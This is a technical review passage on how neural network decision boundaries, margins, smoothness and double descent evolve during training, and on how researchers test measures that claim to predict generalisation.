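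Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the distance to the boundary fell during epochs in which the test error was also falling. The networks were also large enough to keep the boundary further away, as Mickisch and colleagues showed by retraining the same architectures with adversarial training, which replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples. They generated these with projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in a series of small steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance stayed high and declined only slightly. On MNIST, it rose slightly during training, to nearly twice its value under ordinary training.

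Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than the others. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes the boundary towards these images to correct them. Once the boundary passes an image, the image is correctly classified but still close to the boundary, so it lowers the average distance for the correctly classified group. This cannot be the whole explanation, since images that were already correctly classified also moved closer. During adversarial training, the misclassified images kept approaching the boundary while the average distance for all images held steady.

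The choice of loss also affects how far the boundary is from the data. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with cross-entropy to networks trained with a loss that directly rewards distance from the boundary. At the end of training, the estimated average distance from the test images to the boundary was about 70 with cross-entropy and about 100 with the large-margin loss, in the same units.

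An image can be close to the decision boundary in only a few directions, which are the ones DeepFool finds. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that about 90% of test images were vulnerable to a small adversarial change. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, all up to five times as long as the adversarial one. For about 97% of these images, none of the random changes flipped the prediction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/55 of its length in any particular direction, so it hardly moves the image towards a boundary that lies in one specific direction.

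### Why the margin can grow while the distance shrinks

DeepFool's first step gives a simple approximation of the input margin:

input margin ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

Here m is the logit margin, and the denominator is the norm of its gradient with respect to the input. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same approximation. The formula can be well off, as the DeepFool example shows, where the first step covered 1.33 of a true distance of 2. But it makes clear that the distance depends on both the size of the logit margin and how steeply that margin changes with the input. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this:

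| Quantity | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 10 |
| Norm of its input gradient | 1 | 20 |
| Approximate input margin | 2 | 0.5 |
| Size of the weights, ‖θ‖^L | 20 | 80 |
| Normalised margin | 0.1 | 0.125 |

The logit margin grows fivefold and the normalised margin grows by a quarter, but the network also becomes 20 times steeper, so the image ends up four times closer to the decision boundary.

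Lyu and Li's theorem is compatible with this outcome. They note that the input margin is at least the normalised margin divided by β, where β is a Lipschitz constant of the network after its weights are rescaled to length 1. In a fully connected ReLU network, β is at most 1, so the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance. In the table, this bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 while the true distance falls from 2 to 0.5. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w, so dividing the margin by the length of w gives the exact distance. Soudry and colleagues' theorem therefore does imply that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training example.

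The theorems also concern the nearest training example, whereas Mickisch and colleagues averaged over many images, including test images. Lyu and Li's result applies only after the network has fitted its training data perfectly, but the measured distances began to fall long before that. Mickisch and colleagues did not publish gradient norms, so the steepening is an inference. Cross-entropy training usually raises logit margins. If it did so here, the approximation implies that the distance fell because the gradients grew faster than the margins.

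### Growing logits can stop learning

The theorems describe what happens when training continues long after a perfect fit, and several groups have studied that stage directly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small data sets generated by simple rules. A typical task is to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and must predict the rest. Power and colleagues found that accuracy on the unseen pairs could rise from chance to 100% long after the network had fitted the training pairs, and they called this grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights.

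Grokking often happens only with weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They found that once a network fits its training data perfectly, the cross-entropy gradient points largely in the direction that scales up all the logits. Following it lowers the loss without moving the boundary, as tripling the weights did in the worked example at the start. The logits keep growing until the computer's arithmetic can no longer handle them.

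Standard software computes the probability of the correct class as 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is now the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000006 rounds to 1, so once m exceeds about 16.6, the computed probability is exactly 1. The loss for that example and its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit then both become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

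In their experiments, improvement on unseen pairs stopped when softmax collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic, and with small training sets it came before any improvement had begun. They tested whether the missing gradient was the cause by setting the correct class's gradient to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly. Networks that had been stuck at chance level then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights were growing. When they instead removed the logit-scaling part of each gradient step, the networks generalised without the usual delay.

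Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, keep the usual loss but rearrange the calculation so that the small term does not disappear. They used Adam without weight decay to train a network to predict the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margins hit 16.6 at around step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, it rose smoothly to 85%. Accuracy dropped because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which shrinks while the gradients are close to zero. When a few examples fall back below that margin, their gradients reappear and Adam takes a huge step.

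If the smallest margin grows like log t, where t is the number of training steps, plain gradient descent needs roughly exp(16.6), or 16 million, steps to reach a margin of 16.6. Adam gets there much sooner because it divides by the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels the slowdown. Weight decay can halt the growth. Barron and colleagues show that the margin then levels off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in Adam's formula. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this is about 18.4, just above the point at which standard 32-bit calculations fail.

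### Robustness can appear long after a perfect fit

If the boundary eventually moves away from the data, adversarial examples should become harder to find. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tested this by attacking test images with PGD throughout very long training runs. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training began to resist the attacks only after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on the originals. They call this delayed robustness and found it in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks.

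Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the linear regions into which a ReLU network divides the input space. A border between regions is where a ReLU unit switches on or off. To measure how many borders lie near an image, they surround it with a small frame of points, pass the points through the network and count the units that are on for some points and off for others. They call this count local complexity.

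Local complexity usually fell at the start of training and rose while the network was fitting its data. Long afterwards it fell again, and exact plots of two-dimensional slices showed the borders between linear regions moving away from the data points and gathering around the decision boundary. The function therefore became smoother near the data and less smooth at the boundary. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports the early part of this sequence, in which the distance from random inputs to the nearest border first grew and then shrank. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the borders move away so late.

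Larger training sets made delayed robustness appear earlier, and fitting more randomly labelled images made it appear later. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs using the average and spread of the current batch, prevented it or greatly postponed it. Batch normalisation is standard in ResNets, so many networks in practical use may never reach this stage.

The measured robustness might also have been an artefact of the attack, PGD. This attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small or inaccurate to guide the search when the logits are very large, so a network may appear robust even though the boundary is close to the data. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the measurements with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, one of which does not use gradients.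 Robustness still rose late in training in a variety of networks, including a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Fahradyan and colleagues link the movement of the borders to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input x to the border of a unit with weights w and bias b is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. A very large entry in x makes this distance large for every unit whose weight on that entry is large enough.

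In one experiment, setting the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero increased the number of nearby borders and reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Removing four random activations changed little. But removing the largest ones also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the network.

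An image can be far from the borders of linear regions and still be close to the decision boundary. If its linear region reaches the decision boundary, the ratio of logit margin to gradient norm gives its exact distance from that boundary, but the distance need not be large. The rise in accuracy on attacked images is better evidence that the boundary moved away from many of them.

Lyu and Li also found that the boundary moved away from the data when they trained a network on MNIST. From epoch 38, when the training loss was already about 10⁻¹⁰, to epoch 935, the share of training and test images beyond a given distance from the boundary grew. Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the normalised margin more than doubled, but the distances grew little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest this may be because the network's Lipschitz constant also changed during training.

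These late gains are hard to reconcile with the steady decline that Mickisch and colleagues observed, which they say continued when they trained beyond 40 epochs. One possibility is that the decline happens while a network is still fitting its data and the recovery comes much later. Humayun and colleagues' MNIST network trained on only 1,000 images in batches of 200, so the 10,000 steps before it became more robust amounted to 2,000 epochs. The studies also use different measures, which can move in opposite directions. If two images lie 0.02 and 1.0 from the boundary, and later 0.05 and 0.5, the average distance falls from 0.51 to 0.275, but the number of images that withstand a change of size 0.03 rises from one to two.

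## Does the decision surface become simpler or more complicated during training?

A network's decision surface gains detail during training, because the network generally learns simple distinctions before finer ones. The surface's final complexity depends strongly on the network's size. When the training labels are noisy, a network barely large enough to fit its data breaks the input space into many small fragments, whereas a much larger network that fits the same data has smoother boundaries. A boundary can be almost flat or full of bends whether it is close to the data or far from it.

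### Networks learn simple functions first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early progress a linear classifier can account for. In one experiment they trained a convolutional network to tell whether a CIFAR-10 image belongs to the first five classes or the last five. They compared its predictions F with those of a linear classifier L, whose boundary is flat. Their measure uses the mutual information I(F; Y), which is how much knowing F reduces one's uncertainty about the label Y. The conditional version, I(F; Y | L), is the reduction for someone who already knows L. The linear classifier's share of the network's success is

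1 − I(F; Y | L) / I(F; Y)

If the share is 1, the network's prediction adds nothing to the linear classifier's. When the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, the share was 0.80. A dummy classifier that was equally informative about the labels, but gave its correct answers on randomly chosen images, had a share of only 0.31. So the network was largely getting the same images right as the linear classifier. Later it learned distinctions that the linear classifier could not make, without losing the earlier ones. An 18-layer ResNet went through similar stages when compared with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

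Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a simple linear model can fit noise without losing what it learned first. In their set-up, one input number gives the correct label for all but a fraction p of the examples. Each example also has a non-zero value in one of many other positions, which the model can use to memorise it. If SGD starts close enough to the simple rule, it ends up fitting every training example, but its accuracy on new examples is still 1 − p. Memorising does little harm because new examples rarely have non-zero values in the same positions.

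A network can agree with a linear classifier on almost every image and still have a curved boundary, because the two can differ in parts of the input space where there are no images. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the early boundary may be very complex. In a two-dimensional experiment, the training points filled a disc, a wavy curve separated the two classes, and 10% of the labels were wrong. The network's boundary started out almost straight and later followed the curve, and in the last stages the network fitted the wrong labels too. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) shows a similar gradual refinement on two interlocking crescents of points.

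A boundary can also improve without bending. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an example by Refinetti and colleagues in which the boundary stays a straight line throughout training. At first its direction depends only on the average of each class. The line then rotates as the network learns the spread of each class and, later, finer statistics.

### Low frequencies before high ones

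Another way to define simplicity is by frequency, meaning how rapidly a function rises and falls as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, which completed 5, 10, 15 and up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. When they randomly altered the trained weights, the fast waves also deteriorated first. Their explanation is that a function must be steep to oscillate rapidly, that the size of the weights limits how steep a network can be, and that gradient descent increases the weights only gradually.

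For very wide two-layer networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles takes about 100 times as long to learn as one with 5. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another. If this kernel stays constant, the network learns separate patterns, each at its own speed, and learns slowly varying patterns fastest. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that this explains the preference for low frequencies only in certain situations.

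The preference for low frequencies can help generalisation if the noise varies more rapidly than the true function. Rahaman and colleagues tested this by adding a wave to the training targets for MNIST digits. With a high-frequency wave, the loss on held-out images fell early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not the wave, then rose as it learned the wave. The network readily fitted low-frequency waves, which worsened even its best performance on held-out images.

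*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that image classifiers also learn low frequencies first. On CIFAR-10, however, the changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall but lower them near the examples of each class, making it smoother there.

### The first epochs are unstable

Networks do not all reach the same decision surface as they progress from simple to complex functions. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), researchers copied a partly trained ResNet-20 and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made at the start of training ended up in separate low-loss regions, so a network with weights halfway between theirs made many more errors. Copies made after two or three epochs ended up in the same low-loss region. The later the researchers made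 the copies, the more often the finished networks agreed on test images. The tangent kernel changed rapidly in the first epochs and then at a slow, steady rate.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found the same instability with a far smaller disturbance. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on the same batches, and partway through changed one network's weights by an amount of size 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, a change before about step 2,500 led the two networks to disagree on many test images, while the same change after that step had much less effect. For a ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500.

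These experiments compared predictions on test images, not the shape of the boundary. They suggest that chance events in the first few epochs largely determine which decision surface a network ends up with, and that later training refines it.

### A boundary that seemed to simplify

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, reports that the boundary between cats and dogs in a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 became simpler at the end of training. Complicated structures appeared in the boundary near the end, when training accuracy was above 99%, but vanished by the time it reached 100%, leaving an almost straight line.

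Yao's plots show the boundary in a two-dimensional projection of the network's features, not in the input space. The network turns each image into 512 features, from which its last layer computes the logits. Yao projected the features of all the training images of cats and dogs onto the two directions in which they vary most. To colour a point in the resulting plane, Yao averaged all 512 features over the nearest training images and passed the average through the last layer.

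This method cannot show whether the boundary becomes simpler. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between cats and dogs is flat in the 512-dimensional feature space throughout training, and the tangled patterns must come from the projection. Suppose there are three features, and the class depends only on whether the third is positive. If the images vary most in the first two features, the plot leaves out the third. Each point in the plot then takes its colour from whichever images are nearby, which can produce a patchwork even though the boundary is flat. The clean separation at the end is also unsurprising, because any network that classifies all its training images correctly puts the cats and dogs on opposite sides of the flat boundary, even if it was trained on random labels. The boundary in the input space could still be convoluted. Paiton and colleagues avoid these distortions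 by measuring distance and curvature directly in the input space.

The plots do contain some information about the features. By the end of training, the direction of greatest variation alone separated the training images of cats from those of dogs, which a linear last layer does not guarantee. Shortly before the end, cats overlapped more with dogs than with any other class, and such networks also confuse these two classes most often on test images. Yao concludes that the late stages of training indicate how well a network will generalise, but it may be that classes which are hard to separate in the training images are also hard to separate in the test images.

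### Double descent

In classical statistics, test error first falls as a model gets larger and then rises as the model begins to fit noise. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that in a variety of deep networks the error then falls again. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the network is barely large enough to fit its training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the same pattern occurs in linear models and that researchers had described it about three decades earlier.

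A linear model with two weights and two training examples shows why predictions can be so sensitive to noise at the threshold. Let the inputs be (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), both with the correct output 1. The only weights that fit are (1, 0), which give a prediction of 1 for the new input (1, −1). If noise changes the second training output to 1.1, the only weights that fit are (0, 1), and the prediction becomes −1. An error of 0.1 in one training output changes the prediction by 2 because the model has no other way to fit both examples.

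If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many solutions fit. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which usually avoids such extreme reactions. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this kind of regression one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent. Let γ be the number of weights divided by the number of examples, and σ² the variance of the noise in the training outputs. For large problems with independent, equally variable inputs, noise increases the expected squared error on new data by

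σ²γ / (1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ² / (γ − 1) if γ > 1

| Weights per example (γ) | Added error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 |

The formula covers only the error due to noise. A model can also be wrong because it misses part of the true relationship, so the largest model is not always the best. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete theory for deep networks.

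Double descent can also happen while a single network trains. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise to a peak and fall again as it trains. A larger training set moves the peak towards larger models. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) reports that 4.5 times as much data made some medium-sized translation models worse.

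*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* explains double descent over epochs differently. Different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and each part's contribution to test error falls and then rises. If these curves are offset in time, their sum can fall twice. The paper shows that adjusting the step sizes of the parts can remove the double descent.

### Decision regions shatter near the threshold

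Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined the decision surface at the peak. Any three images that do not lie on one line determine a plane in the 3,072-dimensional input space, and each point on it is a pixel-by-pixel mixture of the three. The researchers had the network classify a grid of points on the plane and coloured each point by its predicted class. They chose planes through real images because the network's predictions vary little far from the data. Planes through images with shuffled pixels showed large areas of a single predicted class.

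They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Width is the number of filters in the first group of layers, and the standard is 64. One set of networks was trained with correct labels, and the other with 20% of the training labels wrong. To measure how broken up the decision surface was, they counted the decision regions on each plane and averaged the counts over 1,000 planes. The table describes the networks trained with wrong labels.

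| Width | Test error | Decision regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest among the small networks | Few regions; low confidence |
| 10 | At its peak | Many small, irregular fragments |
| 20 | Falling | Much less fragmented, smoother boundaries |
| 64 | Lower still | Smooth; wrongly labelled images well inside their own regions |

At width 10, the fragments also changed with the random starting weights and the random sample of training data, whereas very narrow and very wide networks gave similar regions each time. This matches the linear example, in which a small change in the data produced a completely different solution.

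Somepalli and colleagues measured how far they could move from an image in random directions before the network's prediction changed. From width 10 upwards, this distance grew with width for all images, including the wrongly labelled ones. The regions of wrong answers around those images therefore grew while the test error fell, so wider networks do not do better by shrinking these regions. The researchers conclude that most of the error at the peak comes from additional fragments that the network does not need in order to fit the wrong labels.

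The counts apply only to two-dimensional slices. Patches of one colour that look separate on a plane may be connected through the other 3,070 dimensions, so a high count shows that the boundary crosses the plane often, but not how many separate regions the whole space contains. The peak also did not coincide exactly with a perfect fit to the training data. At width 10, the networks with noisy labels fitted most of the correctly labelled images but not all the wrongly labelled ones, and training error reached zero only at much larger widths.

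### The function is steepest at the threshold

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured the steepness of the network's function instead of the shape of its boundary. At each training image they computed the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Its largest singular value is the greatest change in the logits per unit of change in the image. They took the root mean square of this value over the training set and called it the empirical Lipschitz constant. It is a form of input Jacobian norm and a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

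They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of widths 1 to 64, using SGD with a fixed step size and neither weight decay nor batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, up to 20% of the labels were wrong. The average norm rose with width up to the interpolation threshold, which was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets trained with 20% wrong labels. It then fell as the networks grew further, closely tracking the test error. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed the same rise and fall, as did transformers trained to translate, where they measured the slope of the loss. The pattern also appeared at test images, at random noise, and in an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. A network of width 64 has over a hundred times as many weights as one of width 5, yet its output changes less when its input changes slightly. Sharpness also peaked at the threshold,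 and they derive an inequality linking input gradients to weight gradients.

Over epochs, the average norm never fell. Every network started with a norm close to zero and became steeper as it fitted the data. What happened next depended on its width:

- Networks well below the threshold could not fit all the labels, and their norms soon levelled off.
- Networks near the threshold fitted the labels slowly, and their norms kept climbing until they were the steepest of all.
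- Much wider networks fitted the labels within fewer epochs, after which their norms grew only slowly.

In the wide networks, test error fell, rose and fell again while the norm kept increasing. The level of the norm therefore tracked test error across widths but not over time, though Gamba and colleagues found that its growth rate was related to the second fall in test error. The steady rise supports the earlier inference that images can get closer to the boundary because the gradients grow faster than the logit margins, although Mickisch and colleagues measured those distances in different networks.

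*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured the slope of the loss, rather than of the logits, with respect to the input. In sufficiently wide networks, the slope of the loss did follow double descent over epochs. As in the worked example at the start, the logits can become steeper while the loss flattens around training inputs that the network fits confidently. Whether a network becomes smoother late in training therefore depends on whether one measures the logits or the loss.

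### How much depends on label noise and regularisation

Researchers often add wrong labels to make double descent easy to see. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that more noise produces a higher peak in test error. When Somepalli and colleagues trained on correct labels, the decision regions changed little beyond width 4. Fragmentation still peaked slightly near width 7, but too weakly to produce a peak in test error. Double descent can also occur without added noise. Gamba and colleagues (2022) found it on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, and attributed it to the difficulty of a data set with few images per class. The translation models that became worse with more data had no added noise either.

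The effect is easier to study without regularisation, but it can also appear with it. The 2022 study also found peaks in test error and in the slope of the loss in ResNet-18s trained with batch normalisation, Adam and randomly altered images. In these networks, test error peaked at a smaller width than the one needed to reach zero training error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent should disappear with common practices such as early stopping. This may be why it generally does not appear when researchers compare language models or vision transformers of increasing size.

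Averaging the predictions of several networks also weakens the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports that with 20% label noise, single networks had a clear peak in test loss, but the averaged predictions of eight networks did not. This fits the finding that networks near the threshold fragment the space differently in each run, since averaging would cancel many of the differences.

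Changing the labels can separate smoothness from low test error, even where the two otherwise rise and fall together. Gamba and colleagues replaced 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Wider networks became smoother around all the training images, whether their labels were right or wrong, but test error showed a second descent only on the untouched classes. When the researchers made every CIFAR-10 label random, the slope of the loss still peaked near the threshold and fell with width, while test accuracy stayed close to chance.

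## How is a claim that some measure predicts generalisation tested?

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for predicting how well a trained network generalises, including margins, weight size and sharpness. These measures use only the network and its training, not test data. To test a measure, researchers train many networks with different settings and compare it with each network's generalisation gap. The main difficulty is that a measure can correlate with the gap merely because it reflects the number of layers.

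### Kendall's rank correlation

Large studies usually compare rankings, because a measure can put networks in the right order even if its values are nowhere near the actual gaps. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here are four networks with invented values:

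| Network | Layers | Step size | Measure | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Large | 1 | 4 |
| B | 8 | Small | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | Large | 3 | 12 |
| D | 2 | Small | 4 | 10 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, all except C and D, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. But four of the six pairs compare an 8-layer network with a 2-layer one, and counting layers would have ordered those four just as well. In the two pairs of equal depth, the measure is right once and wrong once, so it doesn't help in choosing a step size.

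Jiang and colleagues deal with this by computing τ separately within small groups of networks that differ in only one choice. They average the results for each choice, then average over the choices to get a score they call Ψ. In the example, the pairs that differ only in depth (A and C, B and D) both agree, so the average for depth is 1. The pairs that differ only in step size (A and B, C and D) average 0, so Ψ is 0.5. In Jiang and colleagues' own collection of networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

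### Which measures did well

Jiang and colleagues trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven choices with three settings each: batch size, step size, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on photographs of house numbers.

They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. They also trained without randomly altered images. Networks trained on such images generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so a measure could have scored well just by reflecting the training loss.

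The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path through the network. Gradient noise is how much the gradient varies between batches.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
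| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness under random changes to the weights | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness under the worst change, scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random error | 0.71 | 0.49 |

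The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. The bound built on this product ranked the networks in almost the reverse order of their generalisation gaps, although one might expect a smaller product to mean better generalisation. When only depth varied, its score was −0.91, probably because each extra layer adds a factor to the product, while deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. Several norms also rose with dropout, which usually reduces the gap.

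Measures of sharpness did best. They are based on the largest change to the weights that keeps the training error below 10%. The version that uses random changes comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network whose weights are drawn from a distribution.

For the last row of the table, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by the true gap plus random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even this ranking had a Ψ of only 0.49, because changing one setting often changes the gap very little. The best sharpness measure matched that Ψ but was much worse at ranking the whole collection (0.48 against 0.71). It scored 0.82 for depth and 0.76 for step size but only 0.15 for dropout, where the rule of thumb that more dropout means a smaller gap scored 0.97.

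### The worst case instead of the average

A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still always fail in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it is meant to cover, so they judged each measure by its worst result.

One study compared two settings at a time, which differed only in depth, width, step size, training set size or data set. It trained ten networks from different random starts for each setting, giving 100 pairs with one network from each setting, and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which network in a pair would generalise better. It tested 24 measures this way, with 1.6 million comparisons in total. Every measure was wrong about all the pairs in at least one comparison of settings.

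Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the generalisation gaps differed by no more than random variation. For width, this left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues did not do this, so some of their scores may partly reflect noise.

Some measures did better when only one kind of change was involved:

- **Training set size:** Most measures correctly predicted that more data shrinks the gap. A few bounds based on the size of the weights sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
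- **Step size:** Measures based on the size of the weights did best.
- **Depth:** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure of sharpness did well between three and four layers but failed completely between four and five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width:** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%.

Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the error that each measure stays below in 90% of comparisons, and some measures did well by this standard on the house-number photographs alone. The two studies used different networks. Most of those in the first used dropout, while none in the second did. Both studies still found that the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness did well on average and that spectral measures did badly.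 *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) still cites both as evidence that flatness is among the more promising predictors.

### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of a public contest to predict generalisation. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned a single number, meant to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Each of the eight tasks used networks of one general design trained on one data set. Entrants could download two of the tasks, and scores on two more appeared on a public leaderboard. The last four, with pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, decided the winner. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy differed by up to 20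 points between networks of the same architecture.

The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which they computed for each task as follows:

1. Sort the networks into groups that share certain settings, such as depth and step size.
2. For each pair of networks in a group, note which has the higher measure and which has the larger gap.
3. Calculate how much the first answer reduces uncertainty about the second, as a fraction of the total uncertainty.
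4. Repeat this with other settings held fixed, and keep the lowest result.

A measure that detects only depth scores zero because it can't rank networks of the same depth. If either order is equally likely, a measure that orders 77% of pairs correctly scores about 0.23, and so does one that orders 77% wrongly, because the score ignores direction. In the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, the spectral bound scored higher than the path norm on a similar test (0.036 against 0.024), although the spectral bound tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

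*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which averaged 22.9 out of 100 on the final tasks. The entry multiplies two numbers. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the scatter within each class by the distance between classes, computed from the output of the network's first layer. The other is how often the network misclassifies the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images of the same class. An error means that the midpoint between the two images lies outside any decision region of their class.

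The winning measure's score varied widely between tasks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 25.9 for one family of convolutional networks but 0.0 for another, in one of the two public tasks. It scored 44.0 on flower images and 9.2 on clothing images. Two margin-based measures by the same team scored higher than the winner on the leaderboard tasks but lower in the final.

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* that the runner-up tested networks on training images with altered colours, crops and other changes. Their own method mixed pairs of images in varying proportions and summarised how quickly accuracy fell, and it beat the winning score on most tasks. All these methods test the network on artificial new images made from the training data. That is close to measuring test error directly, which may be why they work,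 but it does less to explain why one network generalises better than another.

### Proofs that some measures cannot work

Many measures come from generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on how far a network's true error can exceed its training error. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they bound the largest difference between training error and true error across a whole set of classifiers.

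Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had a logit margin of at least 10. With ten times as much training data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

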